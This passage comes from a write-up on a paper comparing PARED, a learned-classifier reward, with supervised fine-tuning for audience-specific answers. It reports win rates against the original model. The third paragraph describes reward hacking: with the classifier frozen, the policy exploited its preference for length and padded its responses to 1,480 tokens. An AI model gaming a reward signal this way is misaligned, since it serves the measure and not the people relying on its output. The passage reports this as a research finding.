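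In the main experiment, a single 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to answer adults and children differently, with a separate classifier for each audience. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that each trained model won against the original model on 800 held-out prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair of answers in both orders.

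| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED alone does worse than fine-tuning, but with 500 it does better. One would expect this pattern from a small cost class, and here each classifier has only 44 weights besides its constant. With 500 demonstrations, however, the 95% intervals overlap slightly (54.0–61.7% for fine-tuning and 60.6–68.3% for PARED alone), and they do not include variation between training runs.

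The choice of features matters as much as the number of demonstrations. Without the length feature, PARED alone reached 84.6% with 4,000 demonstrations, more than fine-tuning. Wiliński and colleagues also tried training the classifier once and then freezing it. Starting from the fine-tuned model, the policy learned to exploit the classifier's higher scores for longer responses. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the demonstrations, and its win rate was only 58.1%. When they kept training the classifier, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

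PARED also has information that fine-tuning lacks, because two of its features are another model's judgements of quality. A control experiment used the plain average of those two scores as the reward. This did as well as PARED when training started from the original model, at 72.4%. It reached 73.8% when training started from the fine-tuned model, compared with 85.8% for PARED, so the weights learned from the demonstrations seem to help in that case.

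The results vary between models and datasets. On a different set of prompts and demonstrations, PARED alone reached 71.7%, fine-tuning alone 56.1% and the two combined 66.6%. With a Gemma model on the original data, the combination reached 61.8%, but the control that rewarded the two quality scores reached 75.9%.

Better responses also did not always mean closer matching. When PARED started from the original Qwen model, a measure of the distance between the learner's features and the demonstrations' features fell from 0.065 to 0.020. It rose in the reported runs that started from fine-tuned models, even though fine-tuning followed by PARED gave the highest win rate in the main experiment.
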